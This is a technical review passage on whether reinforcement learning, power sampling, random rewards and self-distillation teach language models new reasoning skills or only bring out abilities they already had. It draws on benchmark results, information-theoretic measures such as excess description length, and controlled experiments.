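Abdulsalam and colleagues removed the doubt about pretraining by inventing a small grammar and training a model only on it. The grammar's rules replace short strings with single letters. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". They pretrained the model only on single steps like these, in both directions.

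The test was to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, even the shortest step-by-step solution exceeded this limit, so the model needed shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". Reinforcement learning rewarded only a correct final letter in the right format. A program could check afterwards whether each shortcut followed from the rules.

The pretrained model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 hardest test problems. These 32,768 failures put its average success rate on such problems below about 0.01%. After GRPO, the model solved them reliably within 16 attempts, although they were harder than any problem in its training. During training, it first got better at single steps. Valid shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered single steps after about 12,500.

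Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then stalled, and its shortcuts were mostly invalid. GRPO has an advantage here because it also trains on wrong answers. Suppose 4 of 16 answers to a problem are right, and an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the right answers, so it reinforces the shortcut. GRPO discourages the shortcut because it appears in 75% of the wrong answers but only 50% of the right ones.

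This is the clearest case of new competence among these experiments, because the base model's scores of zero are well established and its training history is fully known. The result still depends on the token limit, since with longer answers the pretrained model might have solved some of these problems one step at a time.

The effect also appeared in a pretrained language model, though less clearly. Qwen3-4B learned shortcuts for simplifying logic circuits. These let it solve, within 16 attempts, problems it had rarely solved in 1,024. The shortcuts still worked when the researchers changed the variables.

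### Whether combining old skills makes a new one

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a strategy that lets a model solve previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining abilities it already has. They add that people acquire cognitive skills in much the same way. Under the definition used here, such a combination is also new competence if the base model could not reach it within the stated budget.

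The argument against calling this new competence is that the trained model only applies func_15 and then func_16, both of which it already knew. On this view, training only connected an existing skill, carrying out steps in order, to a new set of functions. A language model that can follow a recipe has that skill before reinforcement learning begins.

Measuring accuracy on single functions helps to decide between these views. After reinforcement learning on single functions, Yuan and colleagues' model applied one function correctly about 90% of the time. If it had known how to combine functions and its mistakes were independent, it should have solved about 73% of three-function problems (0.9³), but it solved almost none. Intermediate strings can be longer than those it had practised on, which would lower the 73% somewhat, but not to zero. The model therefore lacked a working ability to combine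 the functions. Reinforcement learning on pairs either created this ability or restored it after the first stage had suppressed it.

If the base model's score on the whole task had already been close to the product of its scores on the parts, training would have had little new competence to create. It could have raised the score only by making the model more reliable on each part.

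## Measuring how little is needed to produce the gain

If training only makes an existing ability more reliable, a much smaller change than a full training run should produce much of the gain. Researchers have tried sampling differently from the base model, rewarding its answers at random, and training as few as ten of its weights. When a change that small works, the ability was probably there already. Failure is weaker evidence that the ability was missing, because the researchers may not have found the right change.

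The usual measure is the recovery rate, the share of the trained model's gain that the smaller change reproduces. If training raises the base model's score from 50% to 80%, and a new sampling method raises it from 50% to 74%, the method recovers 80% of the gain. The rate depends heavily on the base model's score, which is easy to measure incorrectly.

### Changing only the sampling

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) changes how answers are drawn from the base model but not the model's weights. The method raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescales the results to add up to 1. An answer that was twice as likely as another then becomes 16 times as likely. This method, called power sampling, is a form of sharpening without training.

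Lowering the temperature applies the same power to each token separately, which can make the most probable answer less likely. In the earlier example, the model usually starts with token A, but its most probable answer starts with B and has a probability of 36%. Low-temperature sampling with a fourth power makes A an even more likely start and cuts the probability of that answer to about 16%. Power sampling applies the fourth power to whole answers instead, which raises the probability to about 78%.

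Sampling from the power distribution exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all possible answers. Karan and Du approximate it with a standard statistical method, Metropolis–Hastings:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the answer so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares the two versions by their probabilities under the power distribution, with a correction for how likely the model was to propose each. It always accepts a better version and sometimes accepts a worse one.
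4. After ten rewrites, the model adds the next block.

The method uses no verifier and no training data. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the results with one final answer per problem were:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 49.8% | 40.0% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 62.8% | 47.8% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 70.6% | 50.8% |
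| GRPO | 78.5% | 74.0% | 40.6% |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling recovers about 87% and 86% of the gain from GRPO. But low temperature alone recovers 67% and 54%, and that would not count as new competence. Power sampling recovers 61% and 70% of the gain that remains above the low-temperature scores. The Phi result is not a useful comparison because GRPO hardly improved that model.

Power sampling generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, so it shows what the base model can do with a larger token budget. That budget is still small compared with the hundreds of attempts in a pass@k test, and the method must produce a single answer without access to the correct one. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes how to sample from the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster, with comparable accuracy.

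### A much lower recovery rate

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with other models and found that power sampling recovered far less of the reinforcement learning gain. On MATH500, it recovered 17.7% of the gain for Qwen3-4B, 19.2% for Qwen3-8B and 26.7% for Llama-3.2-3B. On AIME, it gave no consistent improvement. Qwen3-4B scored 13.75% on AIME 2025 with power sampling, against 9.58% with ordinary sampling, but always taking the most probable token gave 13.33% with a fraction of the computation.

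Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary sampling already used a temperature of 0.6, so the gain they measured for power sampling excluded any improvement from lowering the temperature alone. The baseline can't be the whole explanation, because Karan and Du's method still recovered more than half of the gain over their low-temperature baseline.

The two training runs may also have changed the models in different ways. In Karan and Du's experiment, GRPO lengthened Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average MATH500 answer only slightly, from 600 tokens to 671. Zhang and colleagues' reinforcement learning roughly doubled the length of Qwen3-4B's AIME answers, from 3,248 tokens to 6,504, and the trained model stopped to reconsider far more often. Power sampling favours answers to which the base model assigns high probability, and these may not include long answers with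 frequent reconsideration. With power sampling, the share of AIME responses without a final answer also rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

So sharpening accounts for most of the gain in some training runs and a minority of it in others. A high recovery rate is good evidence of elicitation in the measured run, but not in another model with another training recipe.

### Borrowing a few of the trained model's choices

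In another intervention, Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B and its trained version side by side and compared each model's most probable next token. They let the base model generate the next token unless the two choices differed, in which case they used the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4% of positions. Over 120 AIME problems, the intervention raised first-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. The trained model scored 19.3%.

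The answers were long, so the trained model had plenty of room to steer a solution. In 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, the trained model made about 240 visible changes per response, most of them ordinary changes of wording. The trained model also chose those changes, so the experiment shows where the gain is located in the text but not that the base model could have supplied it. The result therefore doesn't establish that the base model could do 96% of the work and needed only slight help.

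*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) reports a finding that fits this result: power sampling departs from the base model mainly at a few points where the next token is very uncertain. In both cases, a few choices change the rest of the output.

One intervention used only a single word from the trained model, whose answers nearly always began with "Alright". When Zhang and colleagues started the base model's answers with that word and let it generate the rest, its accuracy rose to 13.2%, recovering 35% of the gain from training. This is about as clear a case of elicitation as there is. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because accuracy was only 11.6% when the opening was "Alright, I", and the base model's score varied by about two points between runs.

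Simply inserting other words did not produce the gain. The trained model wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per response on average, and the base model wrote it 0.3 times. A rule that made the base model write "Wait" at predetermined kinds of places lowered its accuracy to 4.5%. The trained model had learned something the rule did not capture about when to stop and check.

### Steering the base model

A model's activations are the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. Steering adds a chosen pattern to those numbers while the model writes, which can make a behaviour such as checking an earlier step more likely without changing any weights. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes a hybrid in which the base model writes every token and steering induces particular kinds of reasoning at particular moments.

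The hybrid reproduced the behaviour of models trained with reinforcement learning well, but was less successful with distilled models. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning behaviours it already has, while distillation adds new behaviours or substantially refines existing ones. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation raised coverage where RLVR did not.

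However, knowing when to do something may itself be a new skill. A chess player who knows every tactic but never notices when to use one doesn't yet play well. Steering shows that the base model already had the parts, just as Yuan and colleagues' model had each string function before it could combine them. The gain is elicitation if the base model could also find the right moments within its budget. If the timing has to come from outside, it is still an open question whether that timing is a new skill.

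### Random rewards

Surprising evidence for elicitation comes from reinforcement learning with rewards unrelated to the answer. Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that such rewards can still improve a model's score. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, random rewards raised the MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1.

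A coin toss gives no information about which answers are right, so the 21.4 points must have come from the model, the questions and instructions in the prompts, or the mechanics of the training. At first sight, only about eight of the 29 points needed a verifier.

The effect turned out to be much narrower than that suggests. Llama and OLMo-2, two other model families, improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the gains for Qwen largely vanished on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer. *Checking the Checkers* sets out three competing explanations:

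- Clipping: GRPO's limit on each update may favour behaviour that the model already finds probable. For Qwen, that would include solving mathematics by writing code.
- Contamination: the model may have seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
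- Model strength: a strong model writes fewer wrong answers for the coin toss to reward, so random training does it less harm. On this account the bias from clipping is too small to matter.

The contamination figures are hard to dismiss. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that this training switches Qwen from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. If so, the training would still be eliciting existing knowledge, but that knowledge would be memorised answers, and the gain would not show how well the model handles new problems.

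This model's score is also unusually easy to change. Karan and Du raised it by 19.4 points on the same test set by lowering the temperature, nearly matching the gain from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's mathematics models are highly sensitive to prompt format, and that training with random rewards and clipping mainly changes how varied the output is. The experiments used different set-ups, so the two gains need not have the same cause. Still, a result obtained only on Qwen2.5-Math and MATH500 is poor evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

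### Random rewards on unseen problems

Contamination can't explain all the gains. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found large gains from random rewards on arithmetic problems they had generated themselves. They used OLMo-2, whose developers publish checkpoints from throughout its training, and compared one from the end of pretraining with one from early in the next stage, which used selected, more task-focused data.

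Both checkpoints trained on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards, so neither had better material to learn from. Each combination of checkpoint and answers had 16 runs:

| Who wrote the answers | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
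| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The run that reached 80% is striking but far from typical. Runs gained 4.5 points on average, which means most achieved little, so random rewards are an unreliable way to train a model.

The best run is still informative as a probe. Picking one run out of 16 takes four bits, so with the random choices fixed in advance, four bits were enough to specify a change that took the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80%. Four bits are too few to teach a model arithmetic, so nearly everything it needed must already have been in place. The same four bits took the earlier checkpoint only to 9.5%.

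The gain also depended on the prompt. Mao and colleagues trained a slightly later checkpoint on questions made of random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no measurement in any run exceeded 23%. The instruction contains no arithmetic, but it gets the model to write the kind of text that arithmetic appears in, and some of the random updates then strengthen it.

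Mao and colleagues define a checkpoint's "reachability" as what further training can attain from it with a stated budget and a stated set of training methods. Checkpoints with the same score can differ widely in reachability. Of two checkpoints that started at 3.5%, one reached 8.5% in its best run with correct rewards, and the other reached 55%. A base model's first-attempt score is therefore a poor guide to how much of a later gain was new.

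Wrong reasoning can have a similar effect in ordinary fine-tuning. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics questions that had correct final answers but worked reasoning taken from other questions. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. They then compressed the LoRA update so heavily that most of its detail disappeared, and accuracy rose to 82.9%, about five points above the original model. Mismatched reasoning can hardly have taught the model arithmetic, so the five-point gain looks like elicitation, perhaps of the right answer format.

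### Training very few parameters

Developers can also limit how much a model learns by restricting how many of its parameters training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the gain from fine-tuning the whole model. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny fraction of a model with billions. The pattern held across several model families, sizes and kinds of task.

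If each parameter holds 16 bits, 100 of them hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, which is about two sentences of plain text. That is too little to teach a model a language, but enough to teach it a formula, a convention or the 12-digit code from the earlier example, which takes only 40 bits. The test therefore rules out large additions to a model's knowledge, but not small ones.

The number of trained parameters is only an upper limit on what the model needed to store. David and colleagues tried to find a tighter limit by compressing LoRA updates after training and looking for the smallest file that kept 90% of the gain. On the same mathematics data, Qwen2.5-7B needed 0.41 bits for each number in the update, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B needed 1.03.

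If fewer bits meant more prior ability, the model that specialises in mathematics should have needed fewer, but it didn't. The comparison isn't quite fair, since 90% of one model's gain is a different target from 90% of another's. But it shows that the size of an update depends on the base model as well as on what the data teaches, so it can't directly measure new competence. An update of this kind to a seven-billion-parameter model contains tens of millions of numbers, so even 0.41 bits each comes to millions of bits. Other training methods might store the same improvement in far fewer bits.

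### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much information a model takes from its training data rather than how much space the update occupies. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), comes from a thought experiment about sending a message.

Alice has a set of questions with their answers. Bob has only the questions. Both have the same base model and have agreed on exactly how to train it. Alice wants Bob to end up with the same trained model, using as few bits as possible:

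1. Both run the model on the first question to get a probability for every possible answer.
2. Alice sends the correct answer in a code based on those probabilities. An answer with probability P costs −log₂ P bits, so a likely answer is cheap and a surprising one is expensive.
3. Both train their copies on that answer, and the copies stay identical.
4. They go on to the next question with the improved model.

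The number of bits in step 2 equals the model's training loss on that answer, measured in bits. If ℓᵢ is the loss on answer i just before the model trains on it, the whole message is ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ bits long. Further passes through the data add nothing to the message, because Bob already has the answers.

Some of those bits pay for details that no training would have made predictable. To remove them, Donoway and colleagues ask what n new answers of the same kind would cost with the finished model. If its average loss on new examples is L, the cost is nL, and

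EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL

The difference, EDL, is the information the model took from the answers and can use on new examples. Suppose the answers are coin tosses. Sending 1,000 of them takes 1,000 bits, and sending another 1,000 using the trained model would still take 1,000 bits, so EDL is zero however well the model has memorised the original set.

For example, two models might be trained on a yes-or-no task that follows a rule. Both start at even odds, so each has a loss of one bit on the first answer, and both end with perfect predictions, so L is zero. One model predicts perfectly after the first example, so its EDL is 1 bit. The other improves evenly over 1,000 examples. Its loss falls from one bit to zero and averages half a bit, so its EDL is about 500 bits. An accuracy test would show both models going from 50% to 100%.

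A single yes-or-no answer can carry more than one bit of information if it is surprising. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to 1,024 rules, and only one of them predicts "yes" for some question. Then "yes" has a probability of 1/1,024, so it carries 10 bits and identifies the rule. The one-bit limit that Donoway and colleagues give for a yes-or-no answer holds only on average or for a model that starts at even odds. A pretrained model may be in this position when it can respond to a prompt in many ways and one demonstration identifies the right one.

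### Different curves for elicitation and teaching

Donoway and colleagues distinguish elicitation from creation, which they call teaching, by how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. It should fall from the start for elicitation, because the first few examples produce most of the gain, but rise at first for teaching.

Suppose a task consists of 100 unrelated yes-or-no facts, and each example asks about one of them at random. The model guesses at even odds until it has seen a fact, and knows it from then on. The table compares this with a task that the model can do after one example. The figures are bits of EDL per training example:

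| Training examples | One example is enough | 100 facts to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.047 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.180 |
| 179 | 0.006 | 0.298 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.100 |

With ten examples, sending the answers takes about 9.5 bits, but the model then knows only about ten of the 100 facts, so the answers to ten new questions would still take about 9.0 bits. The EDL is only about half a bit, less than in the elicitation case, even though everything the model learned was new. A low EDL from a small training set is therefore not enough to distinguish elicitation from new learning without also considering the size of the improvement and the shape of the curve.

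Learning the answer format can also distort the curve. From its first few examples, a model may learn only to write "The answer is 12" instead of "12". Donoway and colleagues therefore advise counting the loss only on the tokens of the answer itself.

*Bits That Count* tests the measure on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and a single training example was often enough to bring out a large part of what a model could do.

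The best check on the method is an experiment that Donoway and colleagues summarise, because the researchers controlled what the model knew beforehand. They taught a model a skill such as multiplication in one notation, then measured how much information it needed to learn the target task. The earlier teaching cut that amount roughly 10- to 100-fold, and the curve changed from the teaching shape to the elicitation shape. When they shuffled the answers, EDL fell to nearly zero, as it should.

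### Where counting bits can mislead

EDL depends on the training method. In the 500-bit example, a lower learning rate might make the model need 2,000 examples to improve by the same amount. The EDL would then double to 1,000 bits, although the ability and the data were the same. Donoway and colleagues reasonably treat this as a real difference between methods, but it means no fixed number of bits separates eliciting an ability from teaching it. A figure for one task is useful mainly when compared with figures for tasks where researchers know whether the model had the ability before training, measured on the same model with the same settings.

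A more basic problem is that a small signal can start a large computation, as the rules of chess did for AlphaZero. Lee and colleagues' network learned to add 100-digit numbers without being given the correct answers to the longer sums. Anyone who counted only the bits supplied would have mistaken this new competence for elicitation.

For the same reason, "trained on one example" means different things in fine-tuning and in reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on one short answer gives the model that answer. A reinforcement learning run that spends 1,000 steps on a single question, with 16 attempts per step, gives the model feedback on 16,000 of its own attempts, which could amount to a great deal of practice.

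Self-generated answers cause a further difficulty, because EDL measures how well a model learns to predict its training answers, whether or not they are right. Suppose a model gives the right answer to each question in a set 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A loop that trains on the most common answer will always train on the wrong one. The first such answer takes about 0.74 bits to encode. If the model immediately learns to give its most common answer every time, its EDL is 0.74 bits, even though its accuracy has fallen from 40% to zero.

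The theory also assumes that all the examples come from one fixed source, but in a self-improvement loop the source changes whenever the model does. Donoway and colleagues developed it for supervised fine-tuning and say that reinforcement learning will need further work. Until then, a safer way to use EDL on a loop is to fine-tune the base model on correct answers from outside the loop and count the bits it takes to match the loop's score. If a few bits are enough, the loop probably created little new competence. If it takes many thousands, the base model may have lacked the ability, or fine-tuning may have been a poor way to elicit it.

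## Testing gains from self-distillation

In self-distillation, the teacher copy of a model is given something the student copy isn't, such as a worked solution. If the student scores higher after training, it may have learned something from the solution. Alternatively, training may have brought out reasoning the model already had, or the student may have memorised the training problems. A few simple controls can distinguish these explanations.

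### How the student learns from its better-informed copy

The student writes an answer y to a question x. The teacher, whose prompt also contains extra, "privileged" information z, only assigns probabilities to the next token at every position in the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The loss that training reduces is

loss = Σₜ D( P(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), P(· | x, z, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

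where D is usually some form of KL divergence. Each update holds the teacher's probabilities fixed, because training could otherwise reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore z.

Suppose the student is differentiating 3x² + 2x and has written "6x". It assigns 30% probability to a plus sign next and 60% to a minus. The teacher, which is given the solution, assigns 90% to the plus and 5% to the minus. The log ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's is about +1.1 for the plus and −2.5 for the minus, so the update favours the plus. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whereas self-distillation provides a separate signal for each token, even when every attempt fails.

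Two versions of self-distillation appeared in January 2026. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). Its teacher sees the model's own correct answer to the same question, if there is one, or feedback on the failed attempt, such as an error message. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), whose teacher sees a reference solution from the training set. A stronger model wrote those solutions, so OPSD gets more outside input than SDPO.

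The two copies in OPSD also differ in their use of Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length in a separate block before answering. Zhao and colleagues turned it on for the teacher and off for the student.

### The reported gains

On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems, SDPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 48.8%, while an improved version of GRPO reached 41.2%. On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% across two models and GRPO averaged 66.6%. SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long as GRPO's on average.

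Zhao and colleagues tested OPSD on three mathematics competitions with thinking mode on. At its best checkpoint, the average score rose from 37.1% to 43.4% for Qwen3-1.7B, from 61.2% to 63.6% for Qwen3-4B, and from 61.8% to 64.8% for Qwen3-8B. At step 100, the two larger models had gained only 0.2 and 1.6 points, respectively.

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues re-examined both methods in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (October 2026), using three controls that anyone with access to the training set-up can apply.

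### Splitting the problems

The original coding experiment used SDPO to train on all 131 problems, with half of each problem's test cases removed. The evaluation used the same problems with all their test cases, so a model could score well by memorising a working program for each.

Adhinarta and colleagues divided the problems themselves into two equal sets, trained on one and tested on the other. The table shows the change in score after 200 steps, in percentage points, averaged over four runs:

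| Model | SDPO, training problems with new test cases | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

The first column shows that after SDPO the model wrote programs that solved the training problems, not just programs that passed the test cases it trained on. But it had learned working programs only for those problems. Qwen3-14B also wrote fewer distinct programs per training problem after SDPO than after GRPO, as it would if it had memorised solutions.

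Each half contains only about 65 problems, so the 6.2-point gap between the methods for Qwen3-8B amounts to about four problems. A gap that small in one model is weak evidence, but in all three models SDPO lowered the score on new problems and GRPO raised it.

SDPO did lead early on the training problems, but with the Qwen models, GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps. The original comparison stopped at around 80 steps.

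The information given to the teacher did affect the student's score in the original coding runs. After 60 steps, the student reached 48.3% when the teacher had the model's own solutions and the program's output, 42.6% with solutions alone, and 39.9% with output alone. But Hübotter and colleagues measured this on the training problems too, so better information may only have helped the model memorise more of them.

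### Testing other domains

A model can also improve on new questions in one subject while getting worse at others. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one domain at a time and tested it on all five:

| Training domain | SDPO, same domain | SDPO, average of the other four | GRPO, average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +22.0 | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | +36.4 | −16.6 | +1.6 |
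| Materials science | +14.5 | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | +13.9 | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | −4.4 | +0.9 | −2.1 |

Accuracy outside the training domain fell in four of the five SDPO cases, sometimes severely. After training on biology, accuracy on materials science dropped from 59.0% to 32.6% on four-option questions, where guessing would score about 25%. SDPO had no overall advantage on the training domains to offset these losses, averaging 66.1% to GRPO's 67.0%.

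SDPO doesn't always cause this much forgetting. Hübotter and colleagues tested their coding model on instruction-following, writing and general knowledge, and its average fell only from 43.5% to 42.4%, slightly less than GRPO's did. The amount of forgetting may depend on the training task or the length of training, so it is worth running this control on each new model.

### Removing the privileged information

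If OPSD's student learns from the reference solution, taking the solution away should reduce the gain. Adhinarta and colleagues compared teachers that saw the right solution, no solution, or the solution to a different problem, with the teacher's thinking mode on or off. For Qwen3-8B, the average scores on the three mathematics competitions were:

| Solution shown to the teacher | Teacher's thinking mode | Student tested with thinking on | Student tested with thinking off |
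|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | – | 63.1% | 19.3% |
| Right solution | On | 65.0% | 33.1% |
| None | On | 65.3% | 44.6% |
| Another problem's solution | On | 65.1% | 33.2% |
| Right solution | Off | 64.6% | 19.5% |
| None | Off | 64.5% | 20.4% |
| Another problem's solution | Off | 64.9% | 19.1% |

With thinking on, every version gained about one or two points, including the version whose teacher had neither a solution nor thinking mode. Since that teacher had almost nothing to teach, part of each gain may come from reporting the best checkpoint, which this comparison also does.

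Among students with thinking mode off, only those whose teacher had it on improved much, and they did best when the teacher saw no solution. In one example, removing the solution barely changed the teacher's token probabilities. The students were learning to behave as though thinking mode were on. Their answers became 2.7 to 5.8 times as long, and up to 69.9% of them contained a stray marker closing a thinking block that the prompt had already closed.

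This gain is elicitation because the base model could already score 63.1% with thinking mode on, and training brought part of that ability into non-thinking mode.

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) reports the same pattern and calls it "reasoning arbitrage". With thinking off, students scored higher when their teacher was given only the problem than when it was also given the solution, by 15.2 points for Qwen3-4B and 8.6 for Qwen3-8B.

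A reference solution can sometimes help, however. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, compared teachers with and without references on 384 held-out problems. Qwen3-1.7B, tested with thinking on, gained 1.8 points from training without a reference and 3.1 from training with a polished solution. The 1.3-point difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the comparison of six kinds of reference. For SmolLM3-3B, a complete reasoning trace added 2.0 points at step 50, but by step 100 every version had fallen below the base model.

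### Whether each update points the right way

Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the methods' gradients, which give the direction in which a training step changes the model's weights. They used GRPO on held-out problems to estimate the direction that would raise the score on new problems, then measured how closely each method's update on the training problems matched it. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite.

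On mathematics with Qwen3-8B, GRPO with thinking off had a similarity of +0.118, and all six versions of OPSD fell between −0.157 and −0.172. On coding, GRPO's similarity was +0.121 and SDPO's was −0.167. For the other two models, SDPO's similarities were slightly positive but below GRPO's.

Adhinarta and colleagues prove that if the teacher's distribution were exactly the one given by the earlier reweighting formula, a self-distillation step towards it would point in the same direction as a GRPO step, which raises the expected reward. The measurements suggest that the real teacher's distribution is quite different.

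One likely reason is that a teacher can use a solution without detecting the errors in the student's attempt. Qiu and Agarwal gave Qwen3-4B problems that it had failed 12 times. Giving it the solution raised its success rate from 1.1% to 64.2%. But when they asked teachers of three sizes whether partial answers were correct so far, the teachers flagged only 13% to 26% of the wrong ones, even when given the solution.

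The gradient result applies only to one small step from the base model. OPSD with a thinking teacher and no solution had a similarity of −0.157, but its score with thinking off rose by 25 points over the whole run. Training can therefore improve scores even when the similarity is negative, though a negative value suggests that the improvement comes from something other than reinforcing the student's own correct answers, in this case from copying the thinking style.

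### When students learn from the supplied information

The best evidence that self-distillation can teach something new comes from tasks that contradict what a model learned in pretraining. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) used arithmetic in base nine and a compass rotated by 90 degrees. On the rotated grid, one cell "down" from (−2, 3) is (−3, 3) instead of the usual (−2, 2). Nobody told the student about the rotation, but the teacher saw reference answers that followed it.

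Both of their models initially scored below 2% on the rotated compass, compared with 20% to 26% on the ordinary version. Across 1,200 training runs, the researchers separately measured acquisition (the gain on the new task) and retention (the change on five general benchmarks). For Qwen2.5-7B on base-nine arithmetic, letting the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, instead of freezing them, raised acquisition by 42 points and lowered retention by only 0.6 points.

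The students could not have got the new conventions from pretraining, so they learned them from supplied information. They may not have needed much, since choosing one of four compass rotations takes only two bits. The base model may already have been able to follow the rule if told it. Testing it with the rule in its prompt would show whether it lacked only the rule or also the skill to apply it.

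Zuin and colleagues also compared self-distillation with ordinary fine-tuning on the same reference answers. Fine-tuned models usually learned more of the new task, but most versions of self-distillation (17 of 20 for Qwen and 14 of 20 for Ministral-3-3B) caused less forgetting for the same amount learned. Their design partly limited forgetting, because they chose the highest learning rate at which no self-distillation run lost more than five points of retention. That may help explain why the forgetting they found was much milder than the cross-domain losses from SDPO.

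Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, got good results from a different kind of teacher information. A critic model went through the student's answer step by step, copied the correct steps word for word and rewrote the wrong ones. The teacher then saw this critique. On 30 held-out mathematics problems, the results in June 2026 were:

| Training | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 12 attempts |
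|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.7% | 76.7% |
| Self-distillation with the reference solution | 30.6% | 86.7% |
| Self-distillation with the step-by-step critique | 35.8% | 90.0% |

Training with the critique scored 16.11 points higher than GRPO and 5.27 points higher than training with the reference solution. A reference solution usually differs from the student's answer in wording and approach, so the teacher's predictions diverge from the student's even where the student is right. The critique avoids this by copying the student's correct steps, so most of the divergence falls near the mistakes.

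The critic, QwQ-32B, was much stronger than the student, Qwen3-1.7B. It is a reasoning model with about 19 times as many parameters, and it also received the reference solution. Its weights stayed frozen, but it was still an outside input.

The critique may also not account for all 16 points. Both self-distillation runs paired a thinking teacher with a student that had thinking off, and neither had a control without privileged information. Much of their lead over GRPO could come from the same transfer of thinking style as in OPSD. The 5.27-point difference between the two runs is better evidence for the critique, because they shared that set-up. But the test had only 30 problems, each measure used its own best checkpoint, and the number of problems solved at least once differed by only one.

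Outside help is even more explicit in Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*. Their teacher saw the actions of a stronger model on customer-service and travel-planning tasks, or hints based on those actions. They report improvements on held-out tasks and on tool-use tasks from other domains. These are better candidates for transferable skill than gains on repeated problems, but the stronger model may have supplied much of that skill. (One of their methods is also called OPSD, but it includes a reward for success and doesn't need reference solutions.)

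### How a confident teacher can harm reasoning

Kim, Luo and colleagues showed in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (March 2026) that language models express less doubt when they are given the solution. They gave 100 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without the full solution, and counted ten words that often express doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe". With the solution, the average count per answer fell from 182.5 to 8.8, and answers shrank from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900.

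They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of one kind or the other:

| Training answers | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Correct, written without the solution | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Correct, written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 65.5% |

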